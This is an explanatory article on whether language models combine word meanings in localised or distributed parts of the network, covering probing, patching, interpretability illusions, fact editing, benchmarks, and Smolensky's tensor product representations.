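# Distributed and localised composition in language models

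## Composition in language and inside a transformer

In the study of language, composition is the combining of word meanings into phrase meanings and of phrase meanings into sentence meanings. Someone who knows the words "small" and "elephant" knows what a small elephant is, even if they have never read the two words together. Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, must also combine words into phrases somehow, since they answer questions about phrases that their training text probably never contained. They do it with long lists of numbers that are learned in training, not designed. Researchers disagree about where in the network the combining happens. Some find it spread over most of the network, while others find a few parts that do much of it. Some in the first group also argue that models need different training or a different design.

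### The principle and four phrases that test it

Linguists start from the principle of compositionality, under which the structure of a complex expression and the meanings of its constituents determine what the expression means (*Compositionality*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2004, revised by Bryan Pickel in 2025). A constituent is a group of words that forms one unit in the structure of a sentence, as "book thieves" does in "book thieves steal". Structure matters because the same words can group in more than one way. In "big dogs and cats", "big" can go with "dogs" alone or with "dogs and cats", and the cats are big only in the second case.

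The logician Richard Montague gave the principle a mathematical form in 1970. Let F be a grammatical rule that joins two expressions a and b, and let m be the function that gives each expression its meaning. The language is compositional if, for every such rule, there is an operation G on meanings for which

m(F(a, b)) = G(m(a), m(b)).

Anyone who knows the meanings of two words and the rule for combining them can work out the meaning of the whole. The result must not depend on the words' spelling or sound.

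The usual argument for the principle of compositionality is that people understand sentences they have never come across, which they could hardly do without building the meaning up from the parts. A related argument is based on recombination, since a speaker who understands "the dog is asleep" and "the cat is awake" can generally understand "the dog is awake" too. The revised encyclopedia entry counts language models as a recent challenge to both arguments. The models can handle new sentences, and if they do so without anything like a compositional semantics inside, then this ability is weaker evidence for compositionality in people than it seemed.

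The formula leaves open what G is, and a few short phrases show how much it has to vary. An easy case is "red car", which picks out the things that are both red and cars, so G can be the overlap of two sets. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, use this to test inferences from "red car" to "car", "vehicle" and "red vehicle".

The last of those inferences fails for "small elephant". A small elephant is an elephant and an animal, but it is a large animal. Overlap in its simple form fails here because what counts as small depends on the noun. Partee (2007), in *Compositionality and coercion in semantics*, discusses the parallel case of "tall". Tom may be a tall 14-year-old and a basketball player without being a tall basketball player. The standard can also depend on more than the noun, since a "really tall snowman" built by a two-year-old differs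 in height from one built by a group of linguistics students. Partee suggests that "tall" may work by overlap if the context supplies the standard of height. On this account, a listener normally interprets the noun first and then adjusts the adjective to it.

An alleged thief may or may not be a thief, so no operation on the set of actual thieves can give the set of alleged thieves. For this reason, Montague and others treated an adjective as a function from properties to properties. "Alleged" takes the property of being a thief and returns the property of being an alleged thief. This treatment also covers "red" and "small", but it puts almost no limit on how an adjective can change the meaning of its noun.

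Idioms are harder still. Liu and Neubig (2022), in *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?*, compare "I own cats and dogs" with "It's raining cats and dogs", where the same three words refer to two kinds of pet in the first sentence and to heavy rain in the second. Defenders of compositionality sometimes reply that an idiom is one long word with its own entry in the mental dictionary, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this begs the question unless there is some reason other than meaning to treat idioms differently from other phrases. Idioms are also numerous, and the linguist Ray Jackendoff estimated that English has about twenty-five thousand. A language model therefore has to build meanings by rule and also recognise when the rule does not apply. Liu and Neubig note that researchers have traced model errors both to too little composition and to too much.

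### How a transformer processes a phrase

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of network that dates from 2017. A program called the tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary. Common words often stay whole, while others are split into pieces that need not correspond to units of meaning. *Where Do LLMs Compose Meaning?* (Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas, 2026) gives the example of "mammal", which is split into "m", "amm" and "al", none of which relates to animals. Composition for such a word has to start with these pieces.

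A table then gives each token a starting vector, or list of numbers, called its embedding. Each token position has its own running vector, the residual stream, which passes through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3). Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel. Each layer reads from it, computes something, and adds the result back in. At any depth, the stream at a position is therefore the token's embedding plus everything that earlier layers have added there. Information stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it by adding its negative. After the last layer, a final step turns the vector at the last position into a probability for each possible next token.

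An activation is a vector that the model computes at a given position and layer. Each layer has two kinds of component that produce these vectors, attention heads and MLPs.

Attention heads move information from one position to another. For each receiving position, a head computes a set of weights over the positions it can draw on, by comparing a "query" vector at the receiving position with a "key" vector at each possible source. It then adds up "value" vectors from those sources in proportion to the weights. Suppose that a head at the position of "elephant" gives a weight of 0.7 to "small" and 0.3 to "elephant" itself. It computes

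0.7 × v(small) + 0.3 × v(elephant),

multiplies the result by an output matrix, and adds the product to the stream at "elephant". Something about "small" is now present at a position where the original token was "elephant". What that something is depends on the matrices that produce the value vectors and the output, and these are separate from the weights. As Elhage and colleagues stress, where a head takes information from is one matter and what it takes is another.

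A head works on a small part of the stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions, while the stream of a large model can have tens of thousands. Two heads can therefore write into the same vector without disturbing each other, as long as they use different subspaces. A subspace is a set of directions, which need not line up with particular entries in the vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* points out that rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. It may therefore be better to ask which directions in the stream hold the meaning of a phrase than which numbers do.

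MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons) are small feed-forward networks. They process each token position independently and in parallel (*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, 2023), so they do not move information between positions. An MLP is made up of neurons, simple units that each respond to some pattern in the incoming vector by adding a vector to the stream. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Because the neurons' response is nonlinear, an MLP can compute things that a weighted sum cannot, and *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) credits MLPs with most of the feature extraction from the text.

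In "small elephant", the MLP at "elephant" cannot use information about "small" until an attention head has moved it there. Without attention, a model cannot compose across tokens at all. Elhage and colleagues show that a model with no layers can learn only which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Once the information has arrived, the architecture allows the combining to happen in the head's own addition, in the next MLP, or gradually over several later layers.

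In models that read from left to right, a mask on the attention weights stops each position from drawing on later ones. In "small elephant", the vector at "small" can reflect that word and anything before it, but not "elephant". Since the noun sets the standard for what counts as small, the combined meaning can appear at "elephant" at the earliest, or at a later token that draws on both words. Similarly, in "raining cats and dogs", the vector at "cats" can reflect "raining" but not "dogs". Only the last position has access to the whole input, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out, so it is the natural place to look for any computation that depends on all of the text. The phrase's meaning could still appear at an earlier position.

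A transformer has many places to look for composition. The model in that paper, Gaperon, has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers at each position. If the tokeniser keeps both words whole, "small elephant" produces 64 vectors, one per token per layer, or 262,144 numbers in total, not counting the outputs of the heads and MLPs.

### Probing, ablation and patching

Three methods supply most of the evidence about what these vectors contain and what the components do. In probing, a researcher records activations from many inputs and trains a small model, the probe, to predict some property of the input from them. If a probe can tell from the vectors at layer 10 whether an inference holds, information about that inference is present there, but the network may not use it.

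Dhar and colleagues found that that gap can be wide. They tested twelve models of 2 to 14 billion parameters, small by current standards, on the inferences about red cars and small elephants. The models' F1 scores (a measure of accuracy that runs here from 0 to 100) were low, between 33.33 and 42.67. Five of the twelve scored exactly 33.33, which is what a model would get by giving the same answer every time on an evenly balanced yes-or-no test. Yet probes on the same models' internal vectors scored consistently above chance, usually best in the middle layers. The vectors therefore contained information relevant to the inferences, but the models' answers mostly did not reflect it. Dhar and colleagues note that their probes cannot show whether the models used this information.

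Ablation tests more directly whether a model uses a component. The residual stream is a sum, and *Weight Patching* (2026) treats each attention head and each MLP neuron as adding a separate term to it. A researcher can therefore replace one term with zero or its average value and measure how much worse the model performs. A large drop in performance suggests that the model relied on that component. If performance doesn't change, the component may be irrelevant to the task, or another component may serve the same function.

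Patching replaces an activation instead of removing it. The researcher runs the model on one input and stores its activations, then runs it on a second input twice, once normally and once with a stored activation substituted for the model's own. If the substitution shifts the output towards what the first input gave, that activation carried information that affects the result. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes how researchers repeat this for many components to find the circuit behind a behaviour. One pitfall is that a substituted activation can put the network into a state that no real text would produce.

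*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) used patching to find where information from the first token reaches the second in words that Llama2-7B's tokeniser splits in two. At the second token, patching had no effect before layer 1. Patching the attention output at layer 1 closed 53% of the gap between the two inputs, more than any other single component at any layer. This locates one step of composition fairly precisely, but whether a component that closes about half the gap counts as "the place" where that step happens depends on how one defines "the place".

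Suppose a model correctly answers that a small elephant is a large animal. Where in these vectors is the combined meaning of "small elephant", and which parts of the network put it there?

Whether composition is localised or distributed matters in practice to people who design models. If a particular attention head carries "alleged" over to "thief", an engineer could check whether it does so when the model summarises a court report, and perhaps repair it if it does not. Elhage and colleagues hope that taking models apart like this will help to explain safety problems and even to anticipate new ones. If no small set of parts handles composition, such checks become much harder, and some researchers would rather change how models are built. Aljaafari and colleagues, who find composition spread across the layers of the models they tested, suggest that recovering explicit structure may take special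 training objectives or changes to the architecture. Either would be expensive in a large model, and would be worth the expense only if composition is in fact distributed and this causes the errors.

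## What distributed and localised mean, and how to test for them

Suppose a model has combined "small" and "elephant" and now holds the information that the animal is large. Researchers who call this information distributed can mean that it involves many neurons, takes up many directions in the residual stream, comes from many attention heads that each add a little, builds up over many layers, or sits at several token positions instead of only at "elephant". "Localised" has five corresponding senses. An experiment usually bears on only one or two of these senses. For example, constituent pooling, which merges the tokens of a phrase into one vector at a chosen layer, bears on layers and token positions, while experiments that swap the word filling a role bear mostly on directions.

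### Localised in one sense, distributed in another

A well-studied example comes from GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. When a sentence first mentions Mary and John and then breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model predicts "Mary", using a signal for whether the repeated name, here John, came first or second. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) searched for this signal with distributed alignment search (DAS). DAS trains a direction so that patching along it, while leaving the rest of the vector alone, changes the model's answer in the intended way. The score was the share of test sentences on which the answer changed as intended.

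One direction in the residual stream at the last token, just after layer 8 (counting from 0), scored 70%. Just before layer 8, the score at that position was about 11%. Single earlier tokens scored close to zero, and a direction trained on 16 earlier tokens together scored only 3%. The signal is therefore localised in direction, token position and, mostly, layer, but it is distributed over heads. No single head in layer 8 scored above 0%, and the two most important heads together scored less than 20%. Wu and colleagues concluded that all the layer's heads contribute.

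Recall can also be localised to one token position but distributed across layers. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) examines how GPT-J-6B recalls general rules. The activations that mattered most were at the last token of the rule's subject, but their importance peaked in layers 2–4 for formulas and verbal descriptions and in layers 13–15 for worked instances.

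A single component can also have several functions. In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) split the weight matrices of heads and MLPs into perpendicular directions. They found several overlapping functions within heads that earlier researchers had given one label, such as "name mover". So even if we could find the head that carries "small" to "elephant", that head might do other things too.

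### Why "distributed over neurons" depends on the axes

A layer with two neurons might represent a feature of strength x along the direction (1,1)/√2, which gives an activation of about (0.71x, 0.71x). Setting either neuron to zero halves the value a later layer gets by projecting the activation onto that direction, so by this test the feature is distributed over the two neurons.

If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, so that the first axis points along (1,1)/√2, the same activation becomes (x, 0) and the feature lies on one axis. If the next step is a matrix multiplication, we can rotate the matrix to match, and the network will compute exactly what it did before. The feature is now localised in one neuron instead of distributed over several, but it occupied a single direction both before and after the rotation. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that the residual stream allows this kind of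 rotation, so it means little that a feature there involves hundreds of the stream's numbers.

Inside an MLP, the rotation changes what the network computes, because each neuron applies a nonlinear function to its own number. ReLU, for example, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so it turns the activation (1, −1) into (1, 0). In the rotated axes, the same activation is (0, −1.41), which ReLU turns into (0, 0). The neuron axes are therefore special wherever a nonlinearity acts on them, and it is meaningful to ask there whether a feature involves one neuron or a thousand.

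Superposition is another reason directions matter. A layer can represent more features than it has neurons if it gives them directions that are not quite perpendicular. For example, two neurons can represent three features with directions 120 degrees apart. When only feature B is active, at strength 1, reading along A's direction gives −0.5, which a ReLU would remove. When A and B are both active at strength 1, the reading for A is 0.5 instead of 1. Superposition therefore works well if features are rarely active together. Because there are more features than axes, no rotation can give every feature its own axis. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) name superposition as one reason researchers have to search for meaningful subspaces instead of listing them as they can list neurons.

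### Storage, computation and use

Even after we choose which kind of part to examine, "where is it?" can mean where the network computes something or where it keeps it. For the name-order signal in GPT-2 Small, these places differ. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the output of the attention heads in layer 8 scored about 48%, against 11% for the residual stream coming into the layer, so these heads compute much of the signal. The stream then carries it to heads in later layers, which use it to pick the name. A probe that finds the signal after layer 8 shows where the model holds it, which may be well after where the model computed it.

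The weights also store facts long-term. A model's weights may link the Eiffel Tower to Paris even while the model is processing a text about cookery. A phrase the model has never seen can't have its own stored meaning, so the weights can contain only information about its parts and some way of combining them.

Activations can also contain information that the model does not use. In each MLP of GPT-2 Small, a matrix turns the activations of 3,072 neurons into 768 numbers for the residual stream. At least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activation space therefore map to zero, and nothing in this null space can affect the model's answer. Makelov and colleagues found that a direction in the null space of the layer 8 MLP clearly separated sentences by the order of the names, so a probe could detect the order from activity that has no effect on the rest of the model.

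### Necessity, sufficiency and the smallest set

A successful probe shows that information is decodable, while interventions test whether a part of the model is necessary or sufficient for a behaviour. If ablating a part spoils the behaviour, the part is necessary. If patching in a part from another run is enough to produce that run's answer, the part is sufficient for the difference between the two inputs. A part can be one without the other. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, leaving out head 6 of layer 8 lowered the score substantially, but head 6 alone scored 0%.

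Most parts fall somewhere in between, so it helps to ask how small a set of parts restores a given share of the behaviour. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, define the share that a set of parts C restores as

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)).

Here m measures how much higher the model scores the right answer than the answer that would suit a contrasting input. N is the whole network, and ∅ is the network with every part ablated. For m(C), the researcher ablates everything outside C. Suppose m is 3.5 for the whole network, 0.5 with everything ablated and 2.9 for some set of ten heads. The ten heads restore (2.9 − 0.5)/(3.5 − 0.5), or 80%, of the behaviour. If instead no set of fewer than a hundred heads came close to 80%, it would be fair to call the behaviour distributed over heads. The researcher chooses the cutoff, which is a good reason to report the whole curve of f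 against the size of the set.

Backup components make necessity hard to establish. Suppose one head carries "small" over to "elephant", and another does so only when the first is missing. Ablating the first head alone would then change nothing. Makelov and colleagues cite earlier work that found such behaviour in language models, including backup name-moving heads in GPT-2 Small. Ablating heads together can reveal backups, but even that model's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs, and a backup may consist of more than one head.

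### A patch that opens an unused pathway

Sufficiency tests can fail in a stranger way when the patch covers a direction instead of a whole component. Makelov and colleagues show how with a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units with values (x, 0, x). The output is 0 times the first unit plus 2 times the second plus 1 times the third, which equals x. Only the third unit contributes to the output. The first varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but is 0 for every input.

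We now patch from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1, along only the direction (1,1,0)/√2. The patch changes the output even though this direction leaves out the third unit. The hidden vectors of the two runs are (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1), and their components along the direction are 5/√2 and 1/√2. The patch multiplies the direction by the difference, 4/√2, and adds the result, (2, 2, 0), to the second vector. The patched vector is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 0×3 + 2×2 + 1×1 = 5.

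The patch took the difference between the two runs from the disconnected unit and used it to push the dormant unit to a value that no input would produce. The output is therefore the same as if the direction carried x, even though the third unit still holds 1.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small and call it an interpretability illusion. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the heads that write the name-order signal and the heads that read it, and earlier work had found no significant role for it. Patching along a direction that DAS found in this MLP reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7% on average, whereas patching the entire MLP increased the preference by 8%. When they removed the direction's null-space part, the reduction fell to 13.5%. They also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so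 such an effect need not depend on anything the MLP has learned.

Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion" because they consider a pathway that a patch can activate to be a fact about the network. They add that a genuine representation may well have a part that later layers ignore, since activations vary in whatever ways the inputs make them vary. To show this, they applied the null-space test to the third unit of the toy network, which plainly produces the output. Removing the part that the output ignores cut the effect to 20%, so the test would wrongly reject this unit. But the effect fell only because they left the remaining piece shorter than length one. At length one it has the full effect. The remaining piece of the illusory direction does too, because both pieces lie along the same line in a network with a single output, so the toy network can't show whether the test is a good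 one.

They also object that the MLP direction flipped the answer in only about 4% of cases, which they count as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues argue that several components usually contribute to an answer, so one that moves the model's preference halfway still matters. The underlying disagreement is about whether a pathway that ordinary inputs leave inactive belongs in an account of how the model works. Such a pathway should not count when the question is where a model composes phrases, because that question is about what happens when the model reads ordinary text.

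Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, offer a more general test. Let Δ be the difference between the two runs' activations, and let w describe how the output responds to small changes in the activation. Patching along a direction d of length one then has an effect of approximately

e(d) = (w · d)(d · Δ),

and the effects of a full set of perpendicular directions add up to the effect of patching everything. Take Δ = (1, 0) and w = (0, 1), so that the input changes only the first number and the output depends only on the second. Patching the whole vector does nothing. But patching along (1,1)/√2 has an effect of 0.5, and patching along (1,−1)/√2 has an effect of −0.5. One part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output back.

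Methods that reward large effects will tend to select such directions. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS in the usual way just before the output, its effect was larger than that of patching the whole state on almost all tasks. Most of the excess disappeared when they changed only the training objective, to match the effect the network itself produces. They advise reporting the effect of patching the whole state alongside that of any learned direction. The MLP direction in GPT-2 Small clearly fails this check, while the direction in the residual stream after layer 8 does much better. Makelov and colleagues measured a reduction of 140.7% along the residual stream direction and 123.6% for the whole stream (above 100%, the model scores the wrong name higher on average). The learned direction somewhat exaggerates the effect, but it does capture a real signal.

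### Locating a fact and editing it

If a model stores a fact in a certain layer, that layer should be the best place to change it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts for which GPT-J gave the right answer. They located each fact by causal tracing, a form of patching. Tracing adds noise to the subject of a sentence so that the model no longer gives the right answer, then restores the original activations a few layers at a time to find which of them bring the answer back. They then made the model give a false answer using ROME, an editing method that alters one MLP weight matrix.

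Tracing results hardly predicted where editing worked. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. ROME succeeded almost everywhere except in the last layer, so tracing may have had little variation left to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact, and tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2%.

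One suggestion is that many layers could store a given fact and that an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. Makelov and colleagues show that a ROME edit is roughly equivalent to an intervention along one direction, which relies heavily on its null-space part. They propose that an edit can therefore work by activating a dormant pathway, whether or not the layer held the fact.

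Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, used probes to select 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B that seemed to represent truthfulness. With a simple steering method, editing these heads improved the model's answers more than editing random heads did. When they optimised the edits, random sets of 16 heads often worked just as well. They also edited 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time, and for five of them the edit was as effective as editing the full model. A successful edit is therefore very weak evidence that a behaviour is located where the edit was made.

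Tracing can still be useful. Hase and colleagues hold that it shows something different, namely where activations carry a fact while the model processes a sentence. How closely tracing results match editing results also varies between models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation across layers of .98 in LLaDA and .33 in Dream. *ZeroUnlearn* (2026) reports that editing the early layers where tracing peaked in Llama-3.1 and Llama-3.2 damaged the models' general abilities. Tracing may not even give a stable location. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), it placed the Eiffel Tower's link to Paris at layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the wording of the sentence. The location of a phrase's meaning could also depend on wording, so the location found with a single sentence template may mostly reflect that template.

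### What the benchmarks show

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB; Mueller et al.) compares methods for locating behaviours on shared tasks and models. One part ranks connections between components by importance and computes f for sets ranging from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. The score is the average distance between f and 1, so lower is better. If a method's sets restored nothing until they contained 10% of the connections, it would score about 0.1 at best.

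In Llama-3.1 8B, random sets of connections scored 0.74 on the task with Mary and John, and the best methods scored 0.01, so a small share of the connections is enough to reproduce that behaviour. On the harder of two sets of school science questions, random sets also scored 0.74, but the best score was 0.18. How localised a behaviour looks also depends on the unit being selected. When methods had to select whole heads and MLPs, the best scores on these two tasks rose to 0.19 and 0.67. Mueller and colleagues attribute this to the fact that including a component means including all of its outgoing connections.

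Another part of MIB tests whether methods can isolate one variable within a vector. One such variable is the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice list. In Gemma-2 2B, DAS isolated this variable with an average accuracy of 77% across layers. The best selection of individual entries reached 63%, and patching the whole vector reached 44%. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations into thousands of features learned without supervision, reached 51%. Directions were also generally better units than single entries on the other tasks.

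Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute DAS's lead on another benchmark, CausalGym, to inflated effects, which is a reason for caution about its lead on MIB. The whole vector has a separate disadvantage on MIB because it carries both the position of the answer and the answer itself, and patching it changes both. Some of DAS's lead there probably reflects a real separation of the position from the answer.

The variable in MIB that most resembles composition is the carried 1 in two-digit addition, which the model would have to compute from two parts of the input. No method isolated it well. DAS reached 65% in the best layer of Llama-3.1 8B, and the results for Gemma-2 2B were at chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may not compute a carried 1, or may represent it in a nonlinear form that no set of directions captures.

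## Whether a distributed vector can hold a structure

The variables in MIB, such as the position of an answer, are single values. A sentence is harder to represent, because a model that has read "cats chase dogs" needs to register both animals and which one does the chasing. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) that neural networks cannot represent this kind of structure unless they implement a symbol system. They were writing about the human mind and criticising connectionism, which models the mind as a network of simple units that pass activity to one another over weighted connections.

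### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

The argument has three premises:

- Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
- Systematicity requires representations with constituents, and processes that act on those constituents.
- Networks have no such constituents unless they implement a symbol system.

McLaughlin (2009), in *Systematicity redux*, presents the result as a dilemma. If connectionists cannot explain systematicity, their theory of the mind fails. If they explain it by building a symbol system out of units, they have not offered an alternative to the symbolic theory.

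Fodor and Pylyshyn illustrate systematicity with someone who learns English from a phrase book. This person could know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. A native speaker who can say one can always say the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn expect animals to be systematic too, so that an animal able to learn to choose the picture where the square is larger than the triangle could also learn to choose the one where the triangle is larger. They admit that this is an empirical question and offer their answer as a bet.

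An older argument relied on productivity, the ability to understand an unlimited number of sentences. Some connectionists rejected it because people struggle with sentences such as "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". The argument from systematicity needs a weaker assumption, since it concerns only short sentences that people do understand.

The second premise is an inference to the best explanation. If "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John" were unanalysed wholes, understanding one would not imply understanding the other, just as knowing "rabbit" does not imply knowing "tree". If both consist of the same words arranged by the same rule, anyone who knows the words and the rule can understand both sentences. The words must also mean roughly the same thing in each. Idioms fail this condition, and Fodor and Pylyshyn point out that "the man kicked the bucket" is not systematic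 with similar literal sentences.

Their notion of a constituent is strict. Suppose a symbolic machine writes P on its tape whenever an expression of the form P&Q appears there. This one rule covers every conjunction, however long, because the expression A is literally part of A&B. In a simple network that draws the same inference, a unit labelled "A&B" excites a unit labelled "A". The label "A&B" has a part that means A, but the unit does not, and swapping the labels would not change the network's behaviour.

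Replacing each unit with a pattern over a thousand units would not help, because the pattern could still have no part that means A. Fodor and Pylyshyn therefore treat the choice between local and distributed representation as irrelevant. In a language model, finding that composition is distributed over neurons or layers does not show that constituents are missing. Showing that would require a separate argument that nothing in the network can recover or use them.

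Critics have denied each premise. According to *Systematicity redux*, some deny that thought is systematic and others say they do not understand the claim. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, deny that connectionists do without structured representations, citing many attempts to build them into networks. Paul Smolensky offered a specific construction. If a constituent is anything that a process can recover from a vector, he denies that networks lack constituents; if it must be a physically separate part, he denies that systematicity requires constituents.

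### The binding problem

Suppose a network represents a sentence by adding up the vectors of its words. If cats = (1, 1) and dogs = (1, −1), then "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" both get the code (1, 1) + (1, −1) = (2, 0), ignoring the verb they share. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, describe this as a case of the binding problem, which cognitive scientists have long studied in the brain. A network has to tie each word or number to its position, or 4 − 7 will get the same code as 7 − 4.

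Attention heads also add vectors, so the problem can arise in a transformer. If a head attends equally to "cats" and "dogs", and their value vectors carry no information about position, the sum will not show which word came first. Some models do not add position vectors to the residual stream. McCoy and colleagues note that in GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, position enters only through the queries and keys, which set the attention weights. The model must therefore have learned to add any information the stream contains about a word's role.

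One solution would be a separate feature for every pairing of a word with a role, such as "cats-as-subject" and "cats-as-object". Fodor and Pylyshyn had already objected that two such features share only the spelling of their names, so a network that has one may well lack the other, and systematicity remains unexplained. The features also fail on "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally". They record that John and Bill are subjects and that Mary and Sally are objects, but not who loves whom. More specific features could fix that, but the network would then need about as many features as there are sentences.

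### Tensor product representations

Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, gives each filler, such as "cats", one vector and each role, such as subject, another. The tensor product f ⊗ r binds them by multiplying every number in f by every number in r, which gives a grid of products. The code for a whole structure is the sum of these grids:

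Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ

Let subject = (1, 1) and object = (1, −1), and keep the word vectors from above. To bind "dogs" to the object role, we multiply the word vector (1, −1) by the role vector (1, −1). The top row of the grid is 1 × (1, −1) = (1, −1), and the bottom row is −1 × (1, −1) = (−1, 1). The table lists each grid's top row, then its bottom row.

| Sentence | Subject's grid | Object's grid | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
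| cats chase dogs | (1, 1), (1, 1) | (1, −1), (−1, 1) | (2, 0), (0, 2) |
| dogs chase cats | (1, 1), (−1, −1) | (1, −1), (1, −1) | (2, 0), (0, −2) |

The two sentences now have different codes. Finding the word that fills a role is called unbinding. We multiply each row of the sum by the role vector, add up the products in each row, and halve the results. For the subject of "cats chase dogs", the rows give 2×1 + 0×1 = 2 and 0×1 + 2×1 = 2. Halving (2, 2) gives (1, 1), or "cats". For the object, the rows give 2×1 + 0×(−1) = 2 and 0×1 + 2×(−1) = −2. Halving (2, −2) gives (1, −1), or "dogs". The same steps on the other code return "dogs" as subject and "cats" as object.

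Every role-filler pair contributes to all four numbers, yet we recover each word exactly. If we set the top-left 2 in the first code to zero, unbinding gives (0, 1) for the subject and (0, −1) for the object, so neither word is recovered correctly.

The code is still localised in direction. If we write each grid as a list of four numbers, the four possible pairs (either word in either role) lie along four perpendicular directions. Rotating the axes would give each pair its own number, as it would for a feature spread over two neurons. Smolensky adds that purely local and fully distributed versions of the code behave equivalently in a linear network, except in how damage affects them and what the network can learn.

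The construction also avoids the objection to "cats-as-subject" features, because "cats" has the same vector in either role and each role has the same vector whichever word fills it. A network that can bind any of its word vectors to any of its role vectors can represent both sentences if it can represent either.

In a trained network, we shouldn't expect to find the grid laid out this plainly. McCoy and colleagues therefore use a more general form:

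W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

We write the summed grid as one long list, multiply it by a matrix W, and add a fixed vector b. W can rotate, stretch or resize the code, and b shifts it. If W keeps different structures distinguishable, a later layer can undo the change, even if the numbers look meaningless to us. McCoy and colleagues propose that trained language models arrive at codes of this form without being designed to, and other researchers have built such codes into their architectures.

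Under this formula, replacing "cats" with "dogs" as the subject must change the code by the same vector whatever the object is, because W acts on each pair separately and b cancels out. A code that assigned an arbitrary vector to each sentence would not have this property.

### When unbinding is exact and when roles crowd each other

Unbinding from the plain sum is exact only if the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, and each role has only one filler. The role vectors above were also perpendicular, so we could unbind with the role vectors themselves.

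Suppose we keep subject = (1, 1) but change object to (1, 0), so that the roles are linearly independent but not perpendicular. "Cats chase dogs" now has the rows (2, 1) and (0, 1). Unbinding the subject as before gives (1.5, 0.5), which is "cats" plus half of "dogs". To remove the half of "dogs", we need a vector whose product with the subject role is 1 and whose product with the object role is 0. The vector (0, 1) meets both conditions, and multiplying the rows by it gives (1, 1), which is exactly "cats". Smolensky proves that such unbinding vectors exist whenever the roles are linearly independent.

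Independence limits the number of roles, because role vectors with N numbers allow at most N independent roles. Beyond that, the roles crowd each other, and no choice of unbinding vectors can separate all of them. Crowding starts earlier if the network unbinds with the role vectors themselves. Smolensky calculates that for random role vectors of length one, the expected size of the intrusion from one other role is

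√(2 / (π(N − 1))).

With N = 100, this is about 0.08. The intrusions together become as large as the right answer at about 13 or 14 pairs, a number that grows only with the square root of N. Smolensky calls the estimate very conservative because it adds up the sizes of the errors, whereas real errors have both signs and partly cancel. A tensor product code can add an eighth word by making every word a little less clear, whereas a network with a separate set of units for each of seven words would have to drop the eighth.

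Structure can also be lost without crowding. If we add the codes for "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats", the rows become (4, 0) and (0, 0), and unbinding either role returns "cats" plus "dogs". The roles are still independent, but each now has two fillers, as in the example of John, Mary, Bill and Sally. One solution is to bind each role to a further vector for its clause, so that "subject of the first clause" differs from "subject of the second". Because the combined roles are products, the network needs only a few new vectors rather than a new feature for every sentence.

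The representation grows with each level of nesting. With word vectors of 100 numbers and role vectors of 10, a single binding takes 1,000 numbers, a second level takes 10,000 and a third takes 100,000. Holographic reduced representations, which Tony Plate introduced in 1991, keep the length fixed by adding up groups of entries in the grid of products. Retrieval is then generally approximate, so the system has to match the noisy result to the nearest known word.

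Holographic codes belong to a family called vector symbolic architectures, along with Multiply-Add-Permute and Binary Spatter Codes. McCoy and colleagues note that all the major members of this family are special cases of the form with W and b. A good fit to that form is therefore evidence that a network uses role-filler structure, but it cannot show which scheme the network uses.

### Whether the constituents can cause anything

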